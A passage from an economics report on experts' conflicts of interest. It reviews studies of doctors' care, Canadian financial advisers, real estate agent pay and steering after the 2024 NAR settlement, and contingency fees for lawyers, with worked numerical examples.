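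The extra operations do not seem to have improved health. In ordinary hospitals, 4.5% of mothers had an infection, and the rate for mothers who were doctors was 1.2 percentage points lower than for comparable mothers. The doctors' babies did no worse. Johnson and Rehavi could not rule out that obstetricians take more care with colleagues. If that were the reason, ordinary patients would still lose out, but teaching them more about childbirth would not help.

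Medical knowledge makes much less difference in other kinds of care. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2019), in *Is Great Information Good Enough?*, used ten years of records from the US military's health system, including those of nearly 35,000 military doctors. They compared doctors with other officers on the same insurance plan, and doctors' families with other officers' families. They chose treatments that medical guidelines clearly identify as worthwhile or wasteful. If doctors generally preferred less medicine, they would have less of both kinds, whereas knowledge would lead them to have more of the worthwhile care and less of the wasteful.

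The doctors received only slightly better care than other officers. Before low-risk surgery, 10% of patients had an unnecessary chest X-ray, and doctors were about 2 percentage points less likely to have one, but they were just as likely to have at least one unnecessary test. Doctors with diabetes were no more likely to get the recommended yearly checks, and even at the favourable end of the margin of error, more than 30% of them did not get them. For most kinds of wasteful care, the difference between doctors and other patients was less than a fifth of the difference between usual practice and the guidelines.

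Experts use their knowledge when they decide alone. Frakes and colleagues cite research by Bronnenberg and others, in which pharmacists chose generic headache pills about 91% of the time and the average shopper 74%. But even an expert patient mostly gets what the clinic usually provides. If a clinic ordered a profitable but useless test for every patient, doctors included, there would be no gap between doctors and other patients. The military results therefore suggest that informing patients would do little to reduce waste, but they do not rule out the clinics' finances as a cause.

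### Advisers who follow their own advice

Many financial advisers in Canada earn commissions from the mutual funds they sell, so it is natural to suspect that they recommend expensive funds for the money. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested this with the accounts of 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers invested their own money in much the same way:

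| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fund fees | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of investments in passive funds, which mostly track an index | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average past-year ranking of the funds they bought (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly trading in ordinary accounts, as a share of the portfolio | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return against a market benchmark, after all fees and commissions | −3.22% | −3.01% |

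The last row applies the formula above. If the benchmark is the best a competent adviser could have achieved, clients lost 3.22% a year, of which 3.01 points is *B* − *E*, the advisers' own shortfall. The own-account comparison captures only the remaining 0.21 points, which is not statistically significant. Advisers therefore served their clients badly even though they treated them almost exactly as they treated themselves. The benchmark is slightly too generous because a real investor would pay something even for an index fund, but correcting for this would leave the proportions much the same.

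Advisers probably don't buy poor funds for themselves to persuade clients to do the same, because they keep buying similar funds when they no longer have clients. More than 400 advisers left the industry during the study, and nearly 90% of them kept a portfolio at the firm. They went on buying actively managed funds that were about as expensive for their type as before. Linnainmaa and colleagues also calculated that working advisers would have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios, because the funds they bought only for themselves did worse. Buying those funds in secret would not have helped persuade clients.

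The similarity could also arise because clients look for advisers who share their tastes. To check this, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed clients who changed advisers because the old one had died, retired or left. Before the change, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with a purchase by the future adviser. Afterwards that share more than quadrupled, so the advisers were influencing what their clients bought.

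Pay could still affect the advice clients get even if every adviser is sincere. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm might hire people who honestly believe in expensive funds. They doubt this happened in their sample, because the advisers ran their own businesses and the firms checked little beyond their licences. But commissions might determine who can make a living as an adviser. Someone who believed in cheap funds that pay little commission might struggle to stay in business, and the advisers with the costliest portfolios had, if anything, more clients than others.

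### Conflict or shared error?

The best sign of a conflict of interest is a gap between how experts treat themselves and their clients that changes with the expert's pay, and only the data on Californian births clearly show one. The higher rents for agents' relatives also suggest a conflict, but the difference is small enough that unrecorded differences in quality could explain it. The Singapore discount suggests that a loyal and well-informed buyer's agent might save a client roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of the price before the agent's fee, but it does not show that any agent withheld that help.

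The main problem with the Canadian advisers was that they shared mistaken beliefs about investing. Making them more loyal would have done little for their clients, because they already followed the advice they gave. The clients needed their advisers to correct those beliefs, or else they needed different advisers. The military doctors are a less clear case, because a clinic's routine can reflect both honest habit and the income it brings in.

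## Would paying real estate agents differently help sellers and buyers?

If agents settle too early because they keep only 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, the obvious remedy is to let them keep more. Suppose a seller pays the agent 25% of everything above a set price and nothing below it. An agent with costs of $200 a week then gains from waiting another week if that is expected to add more than $800 to the price, compared with $13,333 at 1.5%. Waiting benefits the seller and agent combined if it adds more than $200, so the agent would still sometimes sell too early, but most of the conflict over when to sell disappears.

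Such contracts are rare, partly because they put so much risk on the agent. Take a house that should sell for about $300,000, which earns an agent on the ordinary commission $4,500. To earn the same at 25%, the agent needs a set price of $282,000:

| Sale price | Agent's pay at 1.5% of the price | Agent's pay at 25% of the amount above $282,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $270,000 | $4,050 | $0 |
| $282,000 | $4,230 | $0 |
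| $300,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| $310,000 | $4,650 | $7,000 |

If a house sells for 6% less than expected, perhaps only because the month was bad, the ordinary agent loses $270 and the other agent loses the whole fee. Few agents would accept the risk of losing the whole fee without higher pay on average.

The steep contract also gives the agent a reason to take risks at the seller's expense. Suppose a buyer offers $285,000, and refusing leads to a sale at either $300,000 or $260,000 with equal probability. The seller should accept, because refusing brings only $280,000 on average. But the agent earns $750 if the seller accepts and $2,250 on average if the seller refuses, so the agent benefits from advising the seller to refuse.

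Someone has to choose the set price, and the agent knows more than the seller about what the house is worth. If the house should fetch $310,000 and the agent persuades the seller that $300,000 is realistic, the set price will be $10,000 too low and the agent will collect an extra $2,500 for no extra work. A second agent's valuation would help, but *Only 1 in 3 sellers are negotiating agent commissions* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that 65% of 500 recent American sellers surveyed had interviewed just one agent.

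A milder change to agents' pay already exists. At a full-commission firm such as RE/MAX, agents pay the firm fixed fees in advance and keep the whole commission instead of handing over about half. That roughly doubles the agent's marginal share, to 3%, and lowers the gain in sale price needed to justify a week of work that costs the agent $200 to $6,667. But Munneke and Yavas (2001), in *Incentives and Performance in Real Estate Brokerage*, predicted that full-commission agents would get the same prices in the same time as other agents, and their sales data supported this. One possible reason is that an agent who keeps more of every commission also loses more by neglecting other clients, so the cost of another week on one house rises with the agent's share and the gain needed to justify it barely changes. The result is weak evidence about a 25% contract, because $6,667 is still far more than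 most weeks on the market will add.

### Selling without an agent

Owners can also avoid the problem by selling the house themselves. In *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2007) studied home sales in Madison, Wisconsin. They compared sales through FSBOMadison.com, a website for owners selling on their own, with sales through the Multiple Listing Service (MLS), where sellers normally had an agent. Owners who sold on their own kept the commission, and MLS sellers did not get significantly higher prices. But the MLS homes sold faster and were more likely to sell at all.

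The Madison comparison combines a place in the main database with an agent's advice and bargaining, which sellers usually buy together. Bernheim and Meer (2008), in *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, separated the two by studying about 800 homes on land owned by Stanford University. Only faculty and some senior staff may buy there, and the university's housing office lists every home for free, so a seller who hires an agent pays only for the agent's other services. Of 755 sales between 1980 and 2008, 133 involved a seller's agent.

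Bernheim and Meer compared sales of the same home at different times and found that using an agent lowered the price by 5.9% to 7.7%. The lower price and the commission together cost the average seller nearly $100,000. Homes sold through agents fetched more on average only because they were larger and better. Agents may have sold homes faster, but the evidence for that is weaker. After the housing office circulated a draft of the study in late 2006, the share of sellers using an agent fell from 59.5% to 28.6% in a year, which suggests that many had not known how using an agent affected the price.

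This loss is hard to reconcile with the premium that agents get on their own homes. If agents' expertise raises prices at all, their divided loyalty must have lowered prices at Stanford by more than 5.9%, well above even the 3.7% gap in Chicago. Agents may have done unusually badly in a small market where the buyers already knew about every home and one another. Some homes may also have deteriorated between sales in ways not recorded in the data. Bernheim and Meer do not apply their figure to other markets, but their result supports letting sellers buy a listing without the rest of the service. Some agents already offered this for a fixed fee of $200 to $900, although by 2007 eight states required agents to provide a minimum set of services.

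### When the seller pays the buyer's agent

Until August 2024, American sellers routinely paid the buyer's agent as well as their own. The seller agreed on a total commission with the listing agent, who advertised part of it in the multiple listing service (MLS) to any agent who brought a buyer. Agents could see the commission offered on each house, but buyers could not. This counterparty pay gave the buyer's agent two reasons to depart from the buyer's interest.

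Buyers' agents on a percentage commission earned less if they negotiated a lower price. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) cites an industry survey in which the median agent kept 60% of each commission. On a 2.5% fee, such an agent would lose $150 by bargaining the price down by $10,000. Only professional pride and the hope of future business gave the agent a reason to seek a lower price.

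The other was steering. On a $400,000 house, a 2.5% fee would bring the same agent $1,200 more than a 2% fee. Barwick and colleagues looked for steering in 653,475 listings from eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011. Of these, 59% offered the buyer's agent 2.5% and 31% offered 2%. Homes that offered less than 2.5% were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to sell, though they sold for about the same price.

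Low-commission listings might do worse for other reasons, and Barwick and colleagues tested several. The pattern held when they compared the same property at different times, so worse houses are an unlikely explanation. To rule out less effort by listing agents, they paired homes that the same agent had listed in the same year for almost the same pay but with different fees for the buyer's agent. The homes with the lower fee were still less likely to sell. The result also held when they controlled for how patient sellers were, including by comparing different sales by the same seller.

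More recent national figures show a similar pattern. ConsumerAffairs' *Study finds real estate agents steer buyers away from low-commission homes* describes research that sorted homes by how far their fee fell below the local norm. Homes with the lowest fees were 51% less likely to sell than homes at the going rate, but they received only 8% fewer page views on the website of the brokerage Redfin than homes with the highest fees. Buyers browsing for themselves seem to have been nearly as interested in the low-fee homes, so agents are a likelier cause of the lower sales rate than defects in the homes.

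Steering hurts sellers as well as buyers because it penalizes anyone who offers a lower fee. It also protects high commissions, since a firm that undercuts its rivals depends on them to bring it buyers. In Massachusetts, offices with lower rates were much less likely to grow into the largest quarter of firms, and the dominant offices bought an unusually small share of low-fee homes for their clients.

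### One agent or firm on both sides

Agents have more to gain when their brokerage represents both the buyer and the seller. Han and Hong (2015), in *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, report that this happens in about 20% of North American home sales. Some of these deals are good matches, since a large firm may have the house the buyer wants. But firms often pay their agents a bonus for selling the firm's own listings.

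Han and Hong studied one large metropolitan area from 2001 to 2009. Agents who split each commission with their firm steered buyers to in-house listings more often than agents at full-commission firms, especially when the seller's side offered a low fee. The difference shrank substantially after a new law required agents to tell clients in writing that the firm was acting for both sides. Letting agents keep the whole commission therefore seems to reduce this kind of steering, although it did not raise sellers' prices in Munneke and Yavas's data. Han and Hong used a model of how buyers search to estimate that buyers' own preferences explained 64.3% of in-house deals and agents' promotion explained the rest. They estimated the law's benefit to buyers in that market at $690 million, a figure that depends heavily on the model.

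The conflict is sharpest when one agent represents both the seller and the buyer. On a $300,000 sale with a 6% commission, that agent keeps about $9,000 after the firm takes half. If another agent's client bought the house at the same price, the listing agent would keep $4,500. That buyer would have to offer $600,000, far more than is realistic, for the listing agent to earn as much.

The property website Zillow tried to measure what dual agency costs sellers in *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026). It examined more than 15 million sales from 2023 to 2025 and used about 6.8 million of them to study dual agency. The same agent represented both sides in 4.7% of the sales it analysed, and Zillow estimated that those sellers lost about $2,165 each. It compared each sale price with its own automated estimate of the home's value three months earlier, adjusted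 for local price changes. That estimate probably misses much of a home's condition, the same weakness that inflated the gap in Phoenix. Sellers in a hurry may also be more willing to accept a buyer their agent already has.

Zillow has a commercial interest in the result. It runs the most visited real estate app in the United States and does business with agents and lenders, so it benefits when sellers advertise to everyone. Paul Carrillo, an economist who had no part in the work, told the trade publication RISMedia that he found the direction of the results unsurprising but thought the totals in the billions rested on very strong assumptions.

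### Homes sold off the market

An agent can improve the odds of keeping both halves of the commission by not advertising a house publicly. Zillow estimated that sellers whose homes never appeared on the MLS typically got 1.3% less, or about $4,230. But according to Real Estate News' *Pocket listings really do sell for more* (2026), the economist Darren Hayunga found that "pocket" sales in the Dallas area, in which the home entered the MLS only after it had sold, brought 1.7% more. He studied about 700,000 sales between 2002 and 2022, of which about 1% were pocket sales. He controlled for some 50 features and compared homes within the same square kilometre.

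The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different years and Hayunga's premium had mostly disappeared by the end of his study period. The premium was 3.3% from 2016 until May 2020, when a new industry rule required agents to enter a home in the MLS within one business day of advertising it publicly. After that it was 0.9% and no longer statistically significant. Hayunga thinks that before the rule, agents used the extra weeks to find a buyer who especially liked the house. The effect also varies with the home's price. Zillow found the largest loss, 2.2%, among cheaper homes, while Hayunga found a premium of about 8.2% on luxury homes.

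Both methods probably make private sales look better for sellers than they are. A house that fails to sell privately is usually then listed publicly, so the private group contains only the successes. Zillow still found a loss. The owner of an ordinary house would therefore probably lose a modest amount by selling privately, although an owner with an unusual house and a patient agent may do well.

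### The 2024 settlement

Home sellers sued the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' trade body, and several large brokerages over the fee rules, and a jury awarded them $1.8 billion. The defendants then settled for over $1 billion in total, and NAR changed its rules in August 2024. Agents may no longer advertise a buyer's agent's fee on the MLS, and a buyer's agent must sign a written agreement with the buyer before showing them homes. An appeals court upheld the settlement on 19 August 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*).

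Commissions have hardly moved. Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly* and Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025) give these averages for the buyer's agent:

| Quarter | Average fee |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 2.51% |
| Third quarter of 2024, when the rules changed | 2.36% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.43% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.42% |

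The series covers sales connected with Redfin's own business, so it may not match the whole country. RISMedia's surveys showed a larger early drop in the total commission, from 5.64% to 4.96%, according to Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement* (2025). But Williams (2026) wrote in *The Industry Is Shifting* that by September 2026 rates had settled close to their old level and written buyer agreements had become routine. The Consumer Federation of America's *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings* (2026) also found no significant fall, and in December 2026 Ostrowski (2026), in *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money*, explained why the savings had still not come.

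One reason is that the settlement changed where sellers can offer to pay the buyer's agent but did not ban the offers. Many sellers still do so, because a buyer who has to pay the fee in cash may look elsewhere. A written agreement that fixes the agent's fee should weaken the agent's incentive to steer buyers toward particular houses, since the agent should earn the same from any of them. But buyers who must cover whatever the seller does not pay have their own reason to avoid sellers who pay nothing.

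Fifteen states had already required written agreements independently of the settlement, and Federal Reserve researchers found that these laws also had no effect on commission rates, as Inman reported in *Fed: Requiring Buyer Agreements Has No Effect On Commissions* (2025).

Many sellers also do not know what they can ask for. In the July 2026 survey that Dickerson reported, 59% had not known they could decline to pay the buyer's agent. Only a third of those with an agent had asked for a lower commission, but 93% of those who asked got one. Some who asked expected their homes to sell easily, so others might have less success, but the figure suggests that agents' rates are more negotiable than their uniformity implies.

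Having buyers and sellers each pay their own agent would cut commissions by about half, according to an estimate by the economist Gi Heung Kim reported in RISMedia (2025). In *Real Estate Commissions and Homebuying*, Grochulski and Wang (2024) propose tying the pay of buyers' agents to the cost of their work. In their model, buyers view too many homes because showings are currently free to them, and agents earn far more than the showings cost. They estimate the gain from cost-based pay at nearly $40 billion a year.

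Buyers might gain little from lower commissions. In the model Buchak, Matvos and colleagues present in *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare*, house prices tend to rise when commissions fall, because a house is worth more if its owner expects to pay less to sell it later. Most of the benefit then goes to people who already own homes.

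## Do lawyers on contingency fees settle too early or too cheaply?

Contingency fees pay for about 96% of personal injury litigation in the United States (Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, *Competition and Contingency Fees*, 2026). The lawyer usually takes a third of whatever the client recovers, advances the case expenses, and gets nothing if the client loses. The lawyer is therefore also a lender and an insurer, so people who could never pay by the hour can sue.

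A third is more than twenty times the share of an extra dollar that a listing agent keeps, so lawyers have a much better reason than real estate agents to hold out. But a trial also costs a lawyer far more than another week on the market costs an agent. Suppose a defendant offers $90,000 now, and a trial would bring $150,000 on average after another $30,000 of the lawyer's work:

| | Lawyer, after costs | Client | Both together |
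|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Go to trial | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |

The client would gain $40,000 from a trial, but the lawyer would lose $10,000 and so has a reason to recommend the offer. If the client accepts it, they together forgo a $30,000 gain. Under the stopping rule, a lawyer with a one-third share gains from going on only if the award rises by more than three times the cost, and here the $60,000 rise is less than three times the $30,000 cost.

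### Lawyers who demand too much

The same fee can also make a lawyer settle too rarely. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2002), in *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers*, accepted the usual conclusion that a lawyer who would prepare for trial as thoroughly as the client wants will ask the defendant for too little, because the lawyer bears the whole cost of a trial but gets only part of the award. But the fee also discourages preparation, since the lawyer bears the full cost of each extra hour and gets only a share of what it adds to the award. A defendant who expects a badly prepared opponent has less to fear from a trial and will pay less to settle.

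In their example, the plaintiff wins $15,000 if the case succeeds, and an hour of the lawyer's time costs $100. The lawyer can work 10 hours on the trial or 90. The defendant's own trial costs are $3,000 with a probability of 60% and $15,000 with a probability of 40%, and only the defendant knows which. Polinsky and Rubinfeld compared a well-informed client who pays by the hour with a lawyer who decides alone and keeps 25%:

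| | Well-informed client paying by the hour | Lawyer on a 25% fee |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work if there is a trial | 90 | 10 |
| Chance of winning | 90% | 30% |
| Average award | $13,500 | $4,500 |
| Settlement demand | $16,500 | $19,500 |
| Chance that the defendant accepts | 100% | 40% |

The lawyer would spend $9,000 on 90 hours of preparation and earn only $3,375, so the lawyer works 10 hours. If the lawyer prepared for 90 hours, even a defendant with low costs would expect a trial to cost $16,500 and would pay that much to avoid it. The same defendant will pay at most $7,500 when the lawyer prepares for only 10. The lawyer then does slightly better by demanding $19,500, which only a defendant with high costs will accept.

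The client in this example loses heavily because the lawyer prepares too little, not because the demand is too high. With only 10 hours of preparation, a demand of $19,500 brings the client $7,875 on average, while a demand of $7,500 would bring $5,625. The well-informed client collects $16,500 without a trial. A lawyer who rejects offers and goes to court may therefore serve the client just as badly as one who settles in a hurry.

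Polinsky and Rubinfeld showed that contingency fees can lead to too few settlements. The result requires high defence costs to be less common than low ones, and even then it does not always follow. The example also relies on a defendant whose legal bill may be as large as the whole award. Data are needed to find out what effect contingency fees usually have.

### Malpractice claims in Florida

Florida requires insurers to report every medical malpractice claim they close, including its dates, the payment and the cost of the defence. Watanabe (2007), in *Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem*, used these reports to study 5,379 claims against doctors that ended between October 1985 and July 1999, all for death or permanent major injury. About 63% of them settled, and 9% ended in a judgment. In the other 29%, the plaintiff's side dropped the claim and received nothing.

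These abandoned claims make it possible to estimate how much lawyers put their own interests first. A client who pays nothing for the lawyer's time never gains by giving up, but the lawyer does once bad news makes the fee unlikely to cover the cost of the remaining work. The more claims lawyers drop, and the earlier they drop them, the more weight they must be giving to their own fees and costs. In Watanabe's model of the bargaining, a lawyer with a weight of 0 cares only about the client's share, and one with a weight of 1 cares only about the fee minus the costs. He estimated a weight of 0.81, with a margin of error from about 0.74 to 0.89.

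In the $90,000 example, a lawyer with this weight would slightly prefer to settle. Accepting the offer is worth 0.81 × $30,000 + 0.19 × $60,000, or $35,700, and a trial is worth $35,200. At a weight of 0.80 the lawyer would be indifferent. The estimate therefore leaves some room for ethics and reputation. To continue a case, a lawyer who cared only about the fee would need an extra $3 of recovery for each extra $1 of cost, and Watanabe's lawyer would need about $2. Lawyer and client together would do best to continue whenever an extra $1 of cost brings more than $1 of recovery.

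Watanabe then simulated that best rule, which a lawyer would follow after buying the claim outright, and also a law limiting the fee to 20%:

| | Estimated behaviour | Best for lawyer and client together | Fee limited to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped before a lawsuit | 11.3% | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| Claims that become lawsuits | 77.5% | 80.8% | 76.3% |
| Average time to resolution | 23.3 months | 24.3 months | 23.0 months |
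| Average payment | $1.18 million | $1.45 million | $0.94 million |
| Average payment minus the lawyer's costs | $1.15 million | $1.42 million | $0.91 million |

In his introduction he put the joint surplus (the last row) at 15% below the best attainable, but the simulated amounts imply 19%. Much of that gap is probably not wasted value. On an average claim, the best rule adds only about $1,700 to the lawyer's costs but more than $260,000 to the payment. It seems to work largely by making the lawyer a tougher opponent, so most of the plaintiff's gain would come from the insurer.

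The simulated payment of $1.18 million also looks far too high, since real payments averaged about $203,000 across all the claims and a little over $300,000 in the settled ones. Watanabe acknowledged that he needed to bring the model closer to the data. His estimates also imply that plaintiffs start out 96% sure of winning while defendants give them a 3% chance, and that a single piece of bad news destroys the plaintiff's confidence.

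The weight itself depends on an assumption about costs. Watanabe had no figures for what plaintiffs' lawyers spent, so he assumed they spent about as much as the defence. If they spent more, some of the decisions to drop claims that he put down to self-interest would have been sensible ways to cut losses. The study is a draft from March 2007, and he does not seem to have published a revised version. It is decent evidence that Florida lawyers dropped claims their clients would have wanted to pursue, but much weaker evidence on how much this cost.

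### Limits on lawyers' fees

In Watanabe's simulation, limiting the lawyer's fee to 20% raises the client's share of the payment from 67% to 80%, but the average client receives less, about $754,000 instead of $791,000. The payment shrinks because the lawyer has less reason to continue the case, so the defendant can settle for less. Watanabe reports a 13% fall in the joint surplus in his introduction, but his simulated amounts imply 21%.

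Helland and Tabarrok studied an actual limit on contingency fees in Florida and found that settlements took longer after the law changed, whereas in Watanabe's simulation they come slightly sooner. According to Watanabe, they also found that plaintiffs dropped fewer claims, while in his simulation plaintiffs drop more. Fewer dropped claims are hard to reconcile with Helland and Tabarrok's conclusion that hourly fees, which they expected the limit to encourage, bring weaker lawsuits, because weak claims are the ones lawyers usually drop. The disagreement about settlement time is therefore clearer.

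Both studies could be right, because Watanabe's simulation holds constant two things that a real fee limit can change. One is the type of fee. If a limit pushes lawyers into charging by the hour, they no longer have a reason to hurry. But few Florida clients seem to have switched. Sloan and colleagues surveyed Florida malpractice claimants in 1989–90 and found that 99.4% of cases used a contingency fee. The limit was probably already in force then, since Watanabe noted no major change in the relevant law between 1985 and 1999.

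The other explanation is the mix of claims. The simulated lawyers handle the same claims with or without the limit, while real lawyers can turn clients away. If a limit leads them to accept only strong claims, they will drop fewer and may bargain longer over each. This explanation seems more likely, though it does not fit the finding of weaker lawsuits. The simulation is a better guide to how a limit affects claims that lawyers have already accepted than to how it affects who finds a lawyer.

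Engstrom and Holland-Stergar collected evidence on who finds a lawyer. In 2009, Garber and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, asked nearly 1,000 injury lawyers which hypothetical malpractice cases they would take. The lawyers were less willing to take cases when their fees were limited, though their answers may exaggerate the effect, since lawyers have an interest in discouraging such limits. An earlier RAND study estimated that California's sliding limit had cut lawyers' fees by 46%, and its researchers expected lawyers to become choosier. In 1986, Danzon found that fee limits had no systematic effect on the number of claims, but she treated all limits alike, even generous ones such as Oklahoma's 50%.

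Thirteen states limit fees only in malpractice cases. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar consider this the worst place for a limit, because the cases are expensive and often fail. By one count, 43% of malpractice cases bring the lawyer no fee, compared with 3% of car accident cases.

Many of the limits are also sliding scales, which pay the lawyer the smallest share of the last dollars won. Florida's constitution now allows 30% of the first $250,000 and 10% of anything above. Suppose an injured patient there has an offer of $250,000, and a trial would take $30,000 of the lawyer's work and bring an expected $450,000. The trial would add only $20,000 to the lawyer's fee, so the lawyer does better by settling, which loses the patient an expected $180,000. At a flat one-third, the trial would add about $67,000, and the lawyer would want to try the case. A defendant who knows the scale can stand firm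 on an offer near the point where the lawyer's share drops.

Businesses that face lawsuits have nevertheless promoted limits on contingency fees as a way to leave victims with more money. Uber backed a ballot measure in Nevada to cap them all at 20%, the level in Watanabe's simulation. The state's Supreme Court blocked the measure in January 2025 because its description misled voters.

### Payment by the hour or by percentage

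Class actions let researchers compare the two ways of paying lawyers. In a class action, one lawyer or team sues for a large group of people who each have little at stake. The members do not choose the lawyer and have little reason to monitor them, so a judge must approve both the settlement and the fee. Some courts award a percentage of the settlement, while others use the lodestar method, which multiplies the lawyer's reported hours by the local hourly rate.

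Helland and Klick (2006), in *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, studied 408 class actions that ended between 1992 and 1994 in four federal districts. Where courts usually paid by percentage, settlements tended to come early and became less likely as the trial approached. Where courts often used the lodestar method, early settlements were less common, and lawyers became more likely to settle as the trial approached.

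A lawyer paid by the lodestar method has good reason to settle just before trial. Let *S* be the fees the lawyer has earned by then, *L* the extra fees a trial would bring, and *p* the chance of winning. A lawyer who loses gets nothing, so a trial pays only if *p*(*S* + *L*) is greater than *S*. With an even chance of winning, the trial would have to bring in more fees than all the earlier work. In these cases, negotiations lasted 896 days on average and trials lasted nine and a half. The lawyer therefore gains by dragging out negotiations and then accepting almost any settlement the judge will approve, since the fee does not depend on the amount.

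Helland and Klick knew how often each district used the lodestar method but not what each lawyer expected, and the four districts were not a random sample. Still, the pattern closely matches the incentives. Eisenberg and Miller, whose work they cite, found that the method made little difference to fees, so class members in those cases seem to have waited longer without paying their lawyers less.

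The type of fee also affects what lawyers ask for. Kritzer (1987), in *Fee Arrangements and Negotiation*, used interviews with 1,382 lawyers about American court cases that ended in 1978. Among lawyers on contingency fees, 77% made demands or offers only about money, compared with 51% of those paid by the hour. Another 3% of the contingency-fee lawyers made no demands or offers about money, compared with 19% of the hourly lawyers.

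Kritzer illustrated the reason with a textbook case about a woman who buys a faulty used car. A replacement from the dealer's stock, with a longer warranty, might suit both sides better than damages, but it would produce no money from which her lawyer could take a one-third fee. Part of the difference arises earlier, when contingency-fee lawyers turn down cases that will not produce money. When Kritzer looked only at cases whose stakes the lawyers could put in dollars, the difference narrowed to 78% against 63%. He found no systematic difference in how long the two groups spent negotiating, so a client might not notice anything unusual about the lawyer's effort.

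### Why clients don't shop for a better fee

Engstrom and Holland-Stergar found little sign that injury lawyers compete on price. Such competition would let clients look for a fee that suited their case, such as a lower share for an easy claim or a higher one for a claim that needs a trial. In 2024 the researchers' team spent four minutes on each of 500 injury firms' websites looking for the firm's percentage. Only 22 (4.4%) gave one, and only one firm advertised that it charged less than its competitors. The usual fee has stayed near a third for decades. New York records from 1957 show an average of 34% in cases that went to court, and a study of New York agreements from 2004 to 2013 found that the fee was almost always a third.

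Contingency-fee lawyers also seem not to pass savings on to their clients. When Kentucky courts simplified their procedures around 1980, the average case took five months instead of sixteen. Clients who paid by the hour saved about 24%, but contingency-fee clients saved nothing. In the litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, a group of firms paid a quarter of its fee to the referring lawyer in about half of its cases, but it charged clients the same percentage in the rest.

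Engstrom and Holland-Stergar trace this mainly to a lack of information. Clients seldom see prices before they choose a lawyer, and they struggle to judge quality even afterwards. The fee is also easy to ignore, because the client pays it only after winning, perhaps years later, and the lawyer deducts it from the settlement. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar do not conclude that lawyers earn too much. In Wisconsin in the early 1990s, lawyers earned $167 an hour in the typical contingency-fee case, while defence lawyers charged $125 to $140. The difference is modest given that contingency-fee lawyers risked earning nothing.

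The uniform fee still matters for settlement because clients cannot tell from it how a firm will handle their claim. Firms that process car accident claims in bulk, and have non-lawyers negotiate them, charge about the same percentage as specialists who take difficult malpractice cases to trial.

New York already collects some of the missing information. For more than half a century, many injury lawyers there have had to file a closing statement for each claim, showing whether they sued, how much they recovered, and how they divided the money with the client. The statements are confidential. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar propose that every state collect similar statements and publish searchable figures for each firm, so clients could see which firms settle quickly and which recover the most beyond the client's economic losses.

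Firms could improve their figures by refusing difficult cases, as the proposal acknowledges. Evidence is mixed on whether consumers use such data, although lawyers who refer clients to specialists probably would. The statements would also omit the offers a client turned down and what a trial might have brought. They could reveal that a firm settles everything within weeks, but not that a particular settlement was too low.

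### Sharing costs or raising the fee at trial

Polinsky and Rubinfeld proposed a more direct remedy, which is to make the lawyer's share of the costs equal to the lawyer's share of the award. In the $90,000 example, a lawyer who pays a third of the $30,000 cost nets $40,000 from a trial and $30,000 from settling, and so prefers the trial. The client pays the other $20,000 and still nets $80,000 from the trial, compared with $60,000 from settling. Cost sharing also fixes the poor preparation in the 25% fee example. A lawyer who received 25% of the award and paid 25% of the costs would prepare properly, because 90 hours of trial work would earn $1,125 and 10 hours would earn $875.

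However, clients lose part of their insurance. If the $150,000 is the average of an even chance of $300,000 or nothing, a client who loses at trial would owe the lawyer $20,000. The lawyer could instead collect $40,000 of costs if the client wins and nothing otherwise, which is the same on average.

Checking the lawyer's costs is harder. A lawyer who did $30,000 of work and reported $45,000 would collect $30,000 from the client instead of $20,000. The class-action evidence gives some reason to worry, because judges who were supposed to check lawyers' hours do not seem to have prevented delay.

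Some lawyers raise their percentage once a case goes to court, typically from a third to 40%, which avoids the need to check costs. At 40%, the lawyer in the example would net $30,000 from a trial, the same as from settling, and the client would get $90,000. A slightly higher fee would make trial more profitable for the lawyer than settling.

But the increase often applies as soon as the lawyer files a lawsuit. A lawyer who filed one and then accepted the same $90,000 a week later would collect $36,000 instead of $30,000, leaving the client with $6,000 less. A fairer fee would raise the lawyer's share only on money above the existing offer. In this example, that share would have to be more than half to make a trial worthwhile for the lawyer.

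A large increase in the fee at trial can also lead to unnecessary trials. Suppose the offer is $125,000 and the fee is 50% at trial. Settling would leave the lawyer and client $5,000 better off in total, but the lawyer would net $45,000 from a trial and about $41,700 from settling. The client would get about $8,300 less by taking the lawyer's advice to refuse. Something similar seems to have happened in Detroit's criminal courts in the 1980s. Court-appointed lawyers earned $300 for a day of trial and $100 for a guilty plea, and Kritzer cites a judge who blamed the fees for needless trials. The courts then set both fees at $150.

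### The client's right to decide

The client has the legal right to decide whether to settle, but clients rarely go against their lawyer's advice. In the survey by Sloan and colleagues, Florida malpractice claimants settled in every case where their lawyer advised it and in 4.8% of cases where the lawyer advised against it. Watanabe cites this survey to justify treating the lawyer as the decision-maker.

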